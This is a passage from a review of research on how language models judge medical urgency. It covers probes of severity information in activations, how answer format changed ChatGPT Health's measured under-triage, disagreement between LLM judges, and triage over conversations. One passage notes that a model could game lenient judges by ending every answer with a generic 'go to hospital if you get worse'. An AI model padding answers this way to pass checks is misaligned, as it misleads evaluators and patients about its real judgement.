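| Probe within a single source (median) | 0.599 |
| Probe trained on two grading systems and tested on a third | 0.520 |

The word-counting classifier beat the probes, and adding the activations to it did not improve its score for any model. Within one source, the probes lost most of their advantage over guessing, and on a new grading system they did little better than chance. The best probe came from the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which would be odd if the probes were detecting a skill that improves with model size.

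Urgency may well be easier to find than strength of evidence, because a description of a patient usually contains the symptoms that make the case urgent, while a claim's wording contains little information about the trials behind it. But Basu and colleagues report no word-counting baseline and no probe scores within each source, so it is unclear how much of the 0.982 would remain after the same checks.

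Probes can remain useful when only the style of the text changes. Mishra and colleagues rewrote exam questions as patients' messages, shorthand clinical notes and casual posts. Probes trained on the textbook versions lost about 0.10 AUROC on average across the new styles. They lost 0.21 on a different set of exam questions, and rewriting some of those in the style of the training questions did not help. Some probes therefore depend on how a particular test's writers construct its questions and wrong answers, as well as on its prose.

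### Where the answer format has its effect

Researchers can hold the source constant by keeping the case the same and changing only how the model has to answer. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, did this with 60 vignettes and three open models. Each vignette was a patient's message. In one condition, the model answered freely. In the other, the same message ended with instructions to choose one letter: A for monitoring at home, B for a doctor in the next few weeks, C for a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for emergency care now. Two other language models judged the free-text answers. (Answer format also affects leading commercial models, but outsiders cannot examine their activations.)

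The researchers trained probes to identify the 28 cases for which emergency care was an acceptable answer. They tested for this information in the patient's message and at the last token before the model began its answer, where the letter is chosen. The table gives the AUROC for the letter format first, then for free text.

| Model | Correct, letter (%) | Correct, free text (%) | AUROC in the message | AUROC just before the answer |
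|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | 71.7 | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7 | 71.7 | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.836 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0 | 68.3 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

Having to choose a letter lowered the smaller Gemma model's accuracy and raised the larger one's. For Qwen3, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

These models process text from left to right, so instructions that come after the message cannot affect the activations within it. Each model's two AUROCs in the message are therefore effectively the same measurement, and little can be concluded from their being nearly identical. They do show that a probe could detect urgency from the message before the format had any influence.

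The readable severity information weakened clearly between the message and the answer in Gemma 12B and fell to chance level in Qwen3. The drop in Gemma 4B was small enough to be luck. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the format probably acts when the model turns its internal representation of the case into an answer.

Their best evidence for this in Gemma 4B comes from the model's outputs alone. In 13 cases, the model chose the letter for "next few weeks" but recommended care within 24 to 48 hours in free text, which was an acceptable answer. The researchers then attached the four options to the letters in all 23 other possible orders. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to the free-text result. The model tended to choose the same option even when its letter changed, so a simple bias towards the letter B does not explain the original answers. Something about the original pairing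 of letters and options had led the model away from the answer it otherwise gave. Reordering did little to improve accuracy in Gemma 12B or Qwen3, so the differences between their letter and free-text answers must have another cause.

The evidence from sparse autoencoders is weaker. For each layer, Fraile Navarro and colleagues picked three features that respond to medical text. These features were active in the patient's message but inactive just before the answer letter. In the Gemma models, features that respond mainly to the answer instructions accounted for more than 91% of the direct contribution to the choice of letter, by a calculation that ignores the model's remaining layers. But the researchers examined only three of the 16,384 features available for each Gemma layer, and they chose those three for detecting medical topics, not urgency. The inactivity of these features does not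 show that the model no longer represents how ill the patient is.

Sixty cases also leave a lot of room for chance, and the label the probes learned was loose. Only four of the 28 "emergencies" required emergency care, since the reference standard also accepted seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for the other 24.

### Readable information and used information

A successful probe shows that a classifier can detect a property from a model's activations, but not that the model uses that property when it answers. For example, if messages about hazards mention drug names more often than harmless messages do, a probe can detect the hazards from the drug names, even if the model's advice would be the same without those names.

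Urgency could be read from Gemma 4B's activations with an AUROC of 0.95 in the message and 0.87 just before the answer letter. Yet across 1,380 runs with the options reordered, the model chose emergency care twice, compared with 126 times for Gemma 12B. It also answered all four cases that required emergency care incorrectly, whichever format it used. The model may use the urgency information to separate "days" from "weeks", but it almost never uses it to recommend emergency care.

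A probe can also fail to detect information that the model uses. Qwen3's probe did no better than chance just before the answer letter, yet 75% of the letters were correct, so the model must have used information from the case. The probe read layer 31 of 36, and later layers can still retrieve details from the message. It also read the output of a sparse autoencoder that reconstructed Qwen3's activations with an error of about 34%, so the reconstruction may have lost the information.

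Researchers can test whether a model uses severity information by changing its activations and seeing whether its answer changes. Basu and colleagues tried four such methods to correct Qwen 2.5 7B and a second model, and each fixed fewer than half of the missed hazards. The most successful method corrected 19 of Qwen's 79 misses but made it miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had caught before.

These failures do not show that the model ignores severity, because the researchers may have changed the wrong activations, or changed them in only one of several layers that hold the same information. A more direct test would use two versions of a case, one urgent and one harmless, that differ in a single decisive detail. A researcher would copy activations from the urgent version into the model while it processes the harmless one, and check whether the advice becomes urgent. Repeating the test with activations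 from an equally urgent case written in a different style would help rule out an effect of wording. Srirag and colleagues found that the open models they tested gave the correct triage level less probability as a conversation went on, and they propose a similar experiment to find out why.

A probe could be useful even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. Basu and colleagues suggest running one alongside a model as a separate alarm that would send doubtful cases to a person. Such an alarm would be a classifier trained on labelled medical cases, so its successes would be weak evidence of what the model can do with its general training alone. A hospital would also have to test the alarm on its own patients' messages, given how much accuracy Mishra and colleagues' probes lost on unfamiliar questions.

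## How the form of the question changes the rate of missed emergencies

ChatGPT Health missed about half of the emergencies in its best-known test. A second team later gave the same emergencies to other models and changed only the wording of the case and the form of the answer. The share of missed emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%.

### Sixty cases and 960 answers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues ran their main test of it two to four days later (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version contained only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to grade the resulting 60 vignettes from A (monitor at home)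 to D (emergency department now), and they agreed closely (kappa 0.90). Half the vignettes were "clear" cases with one correct level, and half were "edge" cases, for which either of two neighbouring levels was acceptable.

The researchers then varied four details in every vignette: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether someone had commented on the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to care, such as lack of insurance. With two options for each detail, each vignette had 16 variants, so the 60 vignettes produced 960 answers.

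Each message ended with instructions for the service to use only the information in the message, explain its view in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence as a percentage. The service had to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. The table gives the results for the clear cases.

| Correct level | Answers | Correct (%) | Too urgent (%) | Not urgent enough (%) |
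|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, monitor at home | 128 | 35.2 | 64.8 | – |
| B, doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| C, doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9 | 21.9 | 1.2 |
| D, emergency department now | 64 | 48.4 | – | 51.6 |

The service never sent a level-A patient to the emergency department, and when it erred at that level, it usually recommended a routine appointment. Including measurements cut over-triage of level-A cases from 95% to 34%. But some of the excess caution was reasonable. For one patient with a sore throat, all 16 answers recommended staying at home when the vignette included a negative test for strep (a bacterial infection). Without the test result, 13 of 16 recommended seeing a doctor, and their explanations mentioned checking for strep. The physicians labelled both versions A.

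In the edge cases, only 3 of 480 answers fell below the lowest level the physicians considered safe, but when C and D were both acceptable, the service chose C 73% of the time.

### The four vignettes behind the 52%

The headline figure of 52% is 33 errors in 64 answers. Those answers came from only four vignettes, based on two scenarios: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. In all 33 errors, the service recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement breaks the errors down by vignette.

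| Emergency | Version | Under-triaged answers (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | With measurements | 13 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and history only | 15 |
| DKA | With measurements | 5 |
| DKA | Symptoms and history only | 0 |

The service under-triaged the patient in 88% of the asthma answers and 16% of the DKA answers, so the combined rate of 52% describes neither condition. That rate would have been very different with a different choice of emergencies. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the service sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Adding those answers to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate to 17%, but that would be no better an estimate, because the researchers picked these four emergencies for their unmistakable symptoms. They also ran this test on 27 January, when OpenAI may already have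 changed the service.

In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told OPB that the trouble arose in cases with an "element of time". A stroke is an emergency from the first symptom, while the asthma patient was an emergency because of how the attack was likely to progress. This explanation is plausible, but two scenarios are too few to establish it.

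The 64 answers are not 64 independent emergencies, because the 16 variants of a vignette describe the same illness with the same measurements. If a service misjudges that illness once, it will probably do so again when the patient is a woman or has no insurance. A standard formula estimates how many independent cases such a set of answers is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $m$ is the number of variants per vignette, and $\rho$ measures how alike the answers to one vignette are. $\rho$ is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different vignettes, and 1 if they are always identical. The four rates in the table give a $\rho$ of about 0.6, so the 64 answers carry about as much information as 64/10, or roughly six, independent emergencies. Chance could then move the 52% by nearly 40 percentage points either way, compared with 12 points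 if all 64 were independent. Six is itself an overestimate, because the two versions of each scenario describe the same patient.

In the peer review file for the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, one reviewer made a similar objection, pointing out that 960 answers are not 960 separate stress tests if the variations hardly affect the output. The researchers had acknowledged that the emergency sample was small, but argued that the errors they found were unambiguous and could harm patients.

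### Explanations that named the danger

The written explanations are stronger evidence than the percentage. The asthma patient had used his rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, his blood also contained slightly too much carbon dioxide. People who are breathing hard normally have too little, so a raised level can mean that the patient is tiring and may soon stop breathing adequately. One answer correctly called it an early sign of poor ventilation, but discounted it because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences" and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

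In some of its answers about diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), the model identified early or mild DKA from the laboratory results but then described the patient's normal potassium or ability to sip water as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that even mild DKA is by definition an emergency, and suggest that the model confused it with ordinary high blood sugar.

In these answers the service had the relevant medical fact but gave advice that did not fit it. The required letter can't fully explain this, because the service also wrote a reassuring explanation in its own words. But the instructions limited the explanation's length and ruled out questions, so the service may have written something different to an ordinary user.

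The service's stated confidence did little to identify wrong answers. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared answers to the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), a later study that also used four levels from A to D, had a similar result. All 23 answers that under-triaged an emergency came with high confidence.

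### Remarks from friends, and missing crisis messages

A comment such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" had a measurable effect only in the edge cases. The service's recommendation differed from its usual one in 8 of 240 answers (3.3%) without a comment and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one, a fourfold increase. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which does not mean a change was 11.7 times as likely. The odds ratio calculated directly from the counts is about 4.5, while the reported figure comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between vignettes.

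According to the study's abstract, the effect came from friends and relatives who played symptoms down. But the comments also included false alarms, and the reported counts combine the two kinds. Of the 40 changed answers, 21 moved towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent. Of the 32 changes after a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In the clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours, under-triage was slightly less common with a comment (15 of 112 answers) than without one (20 of 112), but the difference could be due to chance.

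Race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect, but the test could not rule out a meaningful one. The service under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, and the data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

The researchers also checked whether the service displayed its "Help is available" banner, which links to the US suicide and crisis line. They wrote two versions of each of seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, and tested each of these 14 vignettes in 16 variants. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 answers, and ten of the vignettes never triggered it.

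In one scenario, where the patient had thought of a method, the banner appeared with all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms and with none when it also included normal blood results. In another, where the patient had no method in mind, the banner appeared 16 times with the blood results and 7 times without them. Including blood results therefore does not consistently suppress the banner.

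The banner was clearly inconsistent, which is a serious fault in a safeguard of this kind. Ramaswamy and colleagues also conclude that it appeared more reliably for patients at lower risk, but the evidence for this is thin. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method, and in 23 of 96 answers to those with active thoughts but no method. In each group, all the appearances came from a single scenario. The main article and its supplement also differ on whether a scenario involving alcohol included a method. The banner's inconsistency is weak evidence about the model's own judgement, because the banner is a feature of the platform. In the scenario where blood results made the banner disappear, the written advice in both versions was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians accepted.

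### The same emergencies in other formats

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the under-triage came from the strict instructions. The researchers released their first results in March and later added a second, more faithful replication. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they tested leading general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead.

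The first study used 17 new scenarios, which language models wrote under a physician's direction. Five models answered them under the strict instructions and then as ordinary messages with no instructions about the answer. Accuracy was 63.6% with the instructions and 70.1% without them.

The answer format made a much larger difference in the asthma case. When told to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 trials, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. Given the same medical content and allowed to answer in free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so every time in both formats. Requiring a letter can therefore make a model seem unable to recognise an emergency that it recognises in free text.

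Something in the combination of the letter and the message's wording caused this effect, not the letter alone. When the researchers described the same asthma scenario in a much shorter patient message, all five models chose the emergency letter in all 25 runs. With a longer, more realistic message, they chose it in 12 of 25.

The second study used the original 60 vignettes, without the variants that added comments and obstacles. An independent physician checked that rewriting the vignettes as patients' messages had not changed the facts or the urgency, and the researchers replaced eight messages that failed. Six models answered in four formats. In the table's results for all 60 vignettes, an answer is correct if it falls within the range the original physicians accepted.

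| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes (%) | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original | Free text | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7 | 50.0 |
| Patient's message | Letter only | 84.4 | 20.8 |

This time free text did worse, and requiring the model to answer with a letter improved the results for patients' messages. Accuracy over all 60 vignettes changed by less than 6 points, while the under-triage rate tripled between the first format and the third. But the emergency figures come from the same four vignettes as the original headline result, so they are equally weak evidence about emergencies in general.

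The 16.7% is not directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's 51.6%, which covers all 16 variants. On the basic versions of the four emergency vignettes, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one. The six models may also be more capable than GPT-5-mini, the small model behind ChatGPT Health. The replication therefore does not show that the original result was wrong for ChatGPT Health.

Other models can be sensitive to things that barely affected ChatGPT Health. In a separate check, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models the exact original prompts for the symptom-only emergencies in all 16 variants. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it for all eight patients with diabetic ketoacidosis whose message included no comment from anyone else, but for only one of the eight whose message included one.

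Extra instructions can also raise or lower accuracy. The researchers asked models to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs attention. With these instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% on the patients' messages, the highest score in either study. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%, down from 81.7% when it answered with only a letter. Each model answered each case only once with these instructions, so small differences mean little, but a 15-point drop is hard to attribute to chance.

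### When "be seen today" counts as a miss

Free-text answers have to be converted to letters before they can be compared with the reference standard. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, act as judges and do this separately, then averaged the results. The table shows how often the six models' answers counted as emergency care for each vignette, and gives both counts where the judges differed.

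| Emergency vignette | Original prompt, letter | Patient's message, free text | Patient's message, letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKA, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Every free-text answer that counted as a miss received a C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For the symptom-only vignettes, the advice was generally to be seen the same day. That is more urgent than C but less urgent than D, and the scale has no level between them.

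The advice was also conditional. For the DKA patient without measurements, a typical answer named DKA as the likely problem and told the patient to check glucose and ketones (the acids that build up in DKA) immediately, to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or checking was impossible, and otherwise to be seen that day. A patient who follows this advice and has a high reading or no meter will be in hospital as quickly as one who received a D. Only a patient with reassuring readings will wait until later in the day.

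The judges scored this plan as C because their instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore such conditions. But if judges gave full credit for any mention of the emergency department, a model could pass every emergency case by ending each answer with "go to hospital if you get worse". A fair score would depend on whether the condition was specific, whether the patient could check it, and whether a frightened or exhausted person would act on it, which is more than one letter can record. By a keyword count, 60% of the 720 free-text answers to patients' messages made urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question.

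The measured rate of under-triage also depended on which judge scored the answers. For free-text answers to the emergency vignettes, one judge's scores gave a rate of 54% with the patients' messages and 46% with the original wording. The other judge's scores gave 46% and 25%. Both judges read the same answers, so these gaps come from scoring alone.

A physician who did not know the judges' scores graded 23 of the answers, a sample the researchers had weighted towards difficult ones. The physician's first grades matched at least one judge on 14 answers and both judges on only 4. When the physician reviewed 15 disputed answers again, they agreed with at least one judge every time about what the model had literally recommended. But the care they considered appropriate fell within the original study's accepted range in only 6 of those 15 cases, so much of the dispute was about the reference standard.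 The physician rated 20 of the 23 answers as safe, though this was one co-author's opinion on a small sample. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which tested tools for patients on several measures, likewise concludes that language-model judges need checking against clinicians and should not replace them.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons why their two studies had opposite results. The cases differed, and the first study's were often more clear-cut. For example, its patient with diabetic ketoacidosis had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting, and every model recommended emergency care in every format. The first study also changed several things at once. Its free-text condition removed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) along with the letter, and some of its messages left out measurements.

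They consider scoring the most important reason, because a judge has to interpret prose but not a letter. That can't be the full explanation, as judges also scored the free text in the first study, where free text did better. The severity of the cases probably determines how much the judge matters. "Go to the emergency department now" leaves little to interpret, whereas a borderline case tends to produce "be seen today", which leaves more. All five models recommended emergency care for the first study's asthma patient in free text, but none of the six did so for the second study's symptom-only asthma patient.

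Having to answer with a letter may also change the model's decision. The models wrote a new answer in each format, so the experiment can't separate a change in advice from a change in how the advice was scored. Researchers could separate the two by having a model write its advice in free text and then choose the letter that best matches it. The researchers narrowed their claim accordingly. In the title of the first version, they blamed the format and "not model capability", which they changed to "not only model capability" in the revised title.

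### The original authors' case and OpenAI's reply

Before the study appeared, the reviewers asked Ramaswamy and colleagues about requiring a letter as the answer. They replied that they chose this format because others can reproduce the results without subjective interpretation. The disagreement between the replication's judges suggests that this is a real advantage. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test other prompts, and the published article lists the forced choice as a limitation.

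They also argued that the test was, if anything, too easy, because real users leave out symptoms and describe them badly. A service that misses emergencies in complete, well-organised vignettes is therefore unlikely to do better with real users. This is a reasonable expectation, but the error rate could still be lower in real use. The shortest asthma message in the replication produced the best results, and real users can answer the service's questions, which the test did not allow.

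The two teams also disagree about the asthma patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite asthma guidelines and argue that no experienced clinician would delay care for someone with signs of approaching respiratory failure. Their case is stronger for the version that includes the carbon dioxide reading than for the symptom-only version, which omits it but keeps the label D. The physician in the replication did not accept that emergency care was the only defensible answer for a patient who can still speak in full sentences. If C were also acceptable for both asthma vignettes, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate would fall from 33 of 64 answers to 5 of 64.

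OpenAI objected that the test was unrealistic. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the service was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access while the company worked on safety. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* reports the company's argument that follow-up questions can change the assessment of risk. In the replication, more than a third of the free-text answers contained a question, which gives the objection some support but does not show that the service would have asked the right questions.

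The product has since changed. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, June 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Physicians reviewed 3,500 responses from this model, older models and other physicians, and found that it missed fewer warning signs and fewer necessary referrals. The announcement gives no under-triage rate. In July, OpenAI replaced the limited early version with a feature for users across the United States and offered paying users a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

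A search found no independent retest of the product on the original vignettes, although Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* says the original team plans to evaluate updated versions. The nearest evidence on breathing problems is *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested newer models on patients' questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. These cases differed from the original vignettes, so the figures can't show how much the service has improved at triaging the asthma patient.

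Newer evidence on suicidal patients is less encouraging. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 answers that called for one, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. This test graded the models' written answers rather than a banner, so it measures their own advice more directly.

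## Judging severity during a conversation

When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let models answer in free text, the models often asked the patient a question that nobody was there to answer. Other researchers have tested models on whole conversations between nurses and patients, and on conversations the models conduct themselves.

A finished record is easier to grade than a live encounter because a clinician has already gathered much of the relevant information. In the ESI handbook's example of a possible ectopic pregnancy, the record includes the fact that the patient's last period was eight weeks ago, which someone thought to ask about. On arrival, she may say only that her stomach hurts. Whoever questions her has to consider pregnancy, realise that the timing of her last period matters more than what she ate last night, and stop asking questions in time to act.

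### Grading a case as it unfolds

Srirag and colleagues tested how well models use a patient's answers, without having the models ask the questions. They showed six models progressively more of each conversation between a nurse and a patient, and asked for an ESI level at five points. The first was after four utterances, which contain the patient's main complaint. The others were a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the rest, and at the end. Language models had written 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and two emergency clinicians had written another 50 (some results for this second set appear to cover only 40). Within each set, most ESI levels had similar numbers of patients.

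The table gives each model's QWK. The first column is for the completed records on which the simulated conversations were based. The last column is for 50 of those conversations, with each model choosing when to decide.

| Model | Completed record | Simulated, first four utterances | Simulated, whole conversation | Clinician-written, whole conversation | Model chooses when to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
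| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.507 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.481 | 0.280 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.629 | 0.295 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.580 | 0.009 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.544 | 0.195 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.614 | 0.016 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at grading completed records, but its score halved when it read conversations about the same patients. Reading a simulated conversation past its opening raised no model's score by as much as 0.02, and it lowered the two Qwen models' scores by more than chance would explain. The models had to answer with only a severity level. When their reasoning modes were switched on, all six scored lower on the whole simulated conversations.

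Models probably do worse on conversations than on records partly because the conversations contain less information. *TriageSim* (Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the program that produced 375 of the 425 simulated conversations. One language model plays the nurse, another plays the patient, and a third has the full record and reveals a vital sign only if the nurse asks for it. Even the simulated nurses that followed guidelines strictly checked vital signs fewer than three times per conversation on average. A model grading the completed record had every reading the hospital had stored. A fairer comparison would limit each record to the facts that came up in its conversation.

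### Three clinicians on the same conversations

The clinicians' results are the best evidence that the conversations still contained enough information to judge severity. Three clinicians read the same 50 simulated conversations as the models, in the same portions, and could commit to a severity level or wait for more. Their QWKs were 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943, while the best model reached 0.295 and two models were at about chance level. The clinicians were a doctor with two years in emergency departments, a nurse with one year and a doctor with three months, and all three became co-authors of the study.

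QWK penalises one-level errors only lightly, so the clinicians could have been one level out for about a quarter of the patients and still scored above 0.9. The models' scores are far too low to be explained by one-level errors alone.

The clinicians also waited longer than the models before deciding. Across the full simulated set, the models made between 68% and 89% of their decisions by the halfway point of the conversation. But deciding early can't be the main reason for the models' low scores, because models that had to read to the end did no better than they had after reading only the opening.

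### Removing and moving the opening complaint

Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the main complaint: they use it to settle on a severity level and barely adjust afterwards. The researchers tested this by deleting parts of the simulated conversations. Deleting the first four utterances lowered the scores by 0.03 to 0.21 at the first checkpoint, while deleting later stretches usually changed little.

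The results at the end of the conversation fit anchoring less well. By then, deleting the opening lowered scores by only 0.01 to 0.09. When the researchers moved the opening to the end, every model finished within 0.04 of its usual score, and shuffling the turns made almost no difference. A model anchored on whatever it read first should have been more sensitive to order. The models seem more likely to be grading by type of complaint, wherever the complaint appears. They could often work out the complaint from the later turns alone, judging by an automatic measure on which their inferred complaints were fairly similar in meaning to the recorded ones.

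The models also found warning signs in those later turns. In the clinician-written conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 5.0 warning signs per level-1 patient and 0.8 per level-5 patient, a sharper contrast than in the simulated conversations.

For the four open models, the researchers also measured the probability each gave to the correct level. They expressed it as surprisal, $-\ln p$, the same quantity as the training loss on a single piece of text. In the simulated conversations, average surprisal rose in all four models between the first and last checkpoints, by 0.74 to 1.82. In Qwen-3.5-9B it rose from 2.22 to 2.96, meaning the typical probability of the correct level fell from 11% to 5%. Giving each of the five levels a probability of 20% would give a surprisal of 1.61, and all four models were already doing worse than that at the first checkpoint.

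Srirag and colleagues take this as a sign that new evidence moves the models away from the right answer. Growing overconfidence could produce the same numbers. Suppose a model grades one patient correctly and another wrongly. As the conversation goes on, the probability it gives the correct level rises from 60% to 99% for the first patient and falls from 10% to 1% for the second. Neither grade changes, but average surprisal rises from 1.41 to 2.31. Gemma-4-31B had the highest surprisal of the four models and graded whole simulated conversations best, which fits the overconfidence explanation. In the clinician-written conversations, surprisal rose in three of the models and fell in the smaller Gemma model.

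### Whether the models fail to combine evidence

The simulated patients were a weak point of the test. In TriageSim, the model playing the patient was given a character, main complaint and pain level, but not the other symptoms that went with the complaint. If the nurse asked whether the pain spread to the arm, the model had to invent an answer. That answer could point to a different level from the recorded one, and if the model being tested changed its grade in response, its new grade would correctly reflect the conversation. But the clinicians read the same invented answers and still came close to the recorded levels.

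The clinicians' scores may also be inflated. The third model in the simulation had access to the correct level and kept the conversation consistent with the record, which may have made the patients unusually typical. Real patients ramble, contradict themselves and forget things, so the clinicians' 0.9 is a poor guide to performance with them. Typical cases should be easier for the models too, so this doesn't explain why they fell so far behind. The size of the gap is less certain, because the clinicians graded only simulated conversations, on which the models did worse.

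The experiments give good evidence that these six models gained little from the later turns of a conversation, and weaker evidence about why. "Failing to combine evidence" is a plausible description, but the experiments do not rule out a simpler problem. For example, the models may know the ESI rules but give too little weight to a vital sign that appears mid-conversation.

Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*. They tested GPT-5.2 on 1,000 cases set during the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. Adding a dialogue to the vital signs and other structured data cut under-triage by 79.7%, and the model identified 94.5% of the high-acuity patients. But GPT-4.1 had written the dialogues from instructions that gave the correct ESI level and described how patients at each level should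 behave. Level-1 patients were to be barely responsive and level-5 patients were mainly to want reassurance, so GPT-5.2 could have inferred the level from this scripted behaviour.

### Real triage conversations in Korea

*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 1,057 triage conversations with real patients at three South Korean hospitals. The models read the transcripts in Korean and had no vital signs unless someone had said them aloud.

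The hospitals use a five-level national scale on which 1 is the most urgent. Patients at levels 1 and 2 were not recorded, because asking them for consent could have delayed treatment. "Urgent" in this study therefore means level 3 (761 patients), and "not urgent" means level 4 or 5 (296 patients). The results can't show whether a model would recognise a patient in immediate danger.

Each model answered once with brief instructions and once with a longer prompt that included three worked examples and encouraged it to choose a more urgent grade when in doubt. All figures are percentages.

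| Model | Sensitivity, brief prompt | Specificity, brief prompt | Sensitivity, longer prompt | Specificity, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.1 | 72.3 | 54.1 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.3 | 42.9 | 72.4 | 58.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4 | 66.6 | 55.6 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.9 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 33.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.9 | 23.3 | 85.0 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.5 | 58.1 | 84.2 | 45.6 |
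| DeepSeek R1 | 39.2 | 72.3 | 60.6 | 61.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash with the brief prompt had the highest accuracy, at 73.8%, but a rule that called every patient urgent would have scored 72.0%. Despite the similar accuracy, the model showed some judgement, flagging 68% of the urgent patients and only 11% of the others. With the longer prompt, it flagged 89% of the urgent patients and 67% of the others, so it was much worse at telling the two groups apart, although its accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash with the brief prompt did worse than guessing, since it flagged a larger share of the non-urgent patients than of the urgent ones.

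Lee and colleagues then looked at 62 cases where GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini 2.5 models agreed with each other but not with the nurse. They attributed four of the disagreements to errors by the nurse. The models had over-triaged 26 of the 62 patients, and 13 of those had minor injuries and had mentioned pain or bleeding. This resembles the reliance on the type of complaint seen in the simulated conversations. Of the 36 under-triaged patients, 12 had been referred by an outpatient clinic or another hospital, which the conversation did not make clear. A model that could ask whether another doctor had sent them might have graded some of these patients correctly.

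### Asking for missing information

In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) had eleven models play the nurse and interview the same simulated patients for up to ten rounds. Each patient could reveal only facts from a real emergency record, and neither the nurse nor the patient saw the recorded ESI level.

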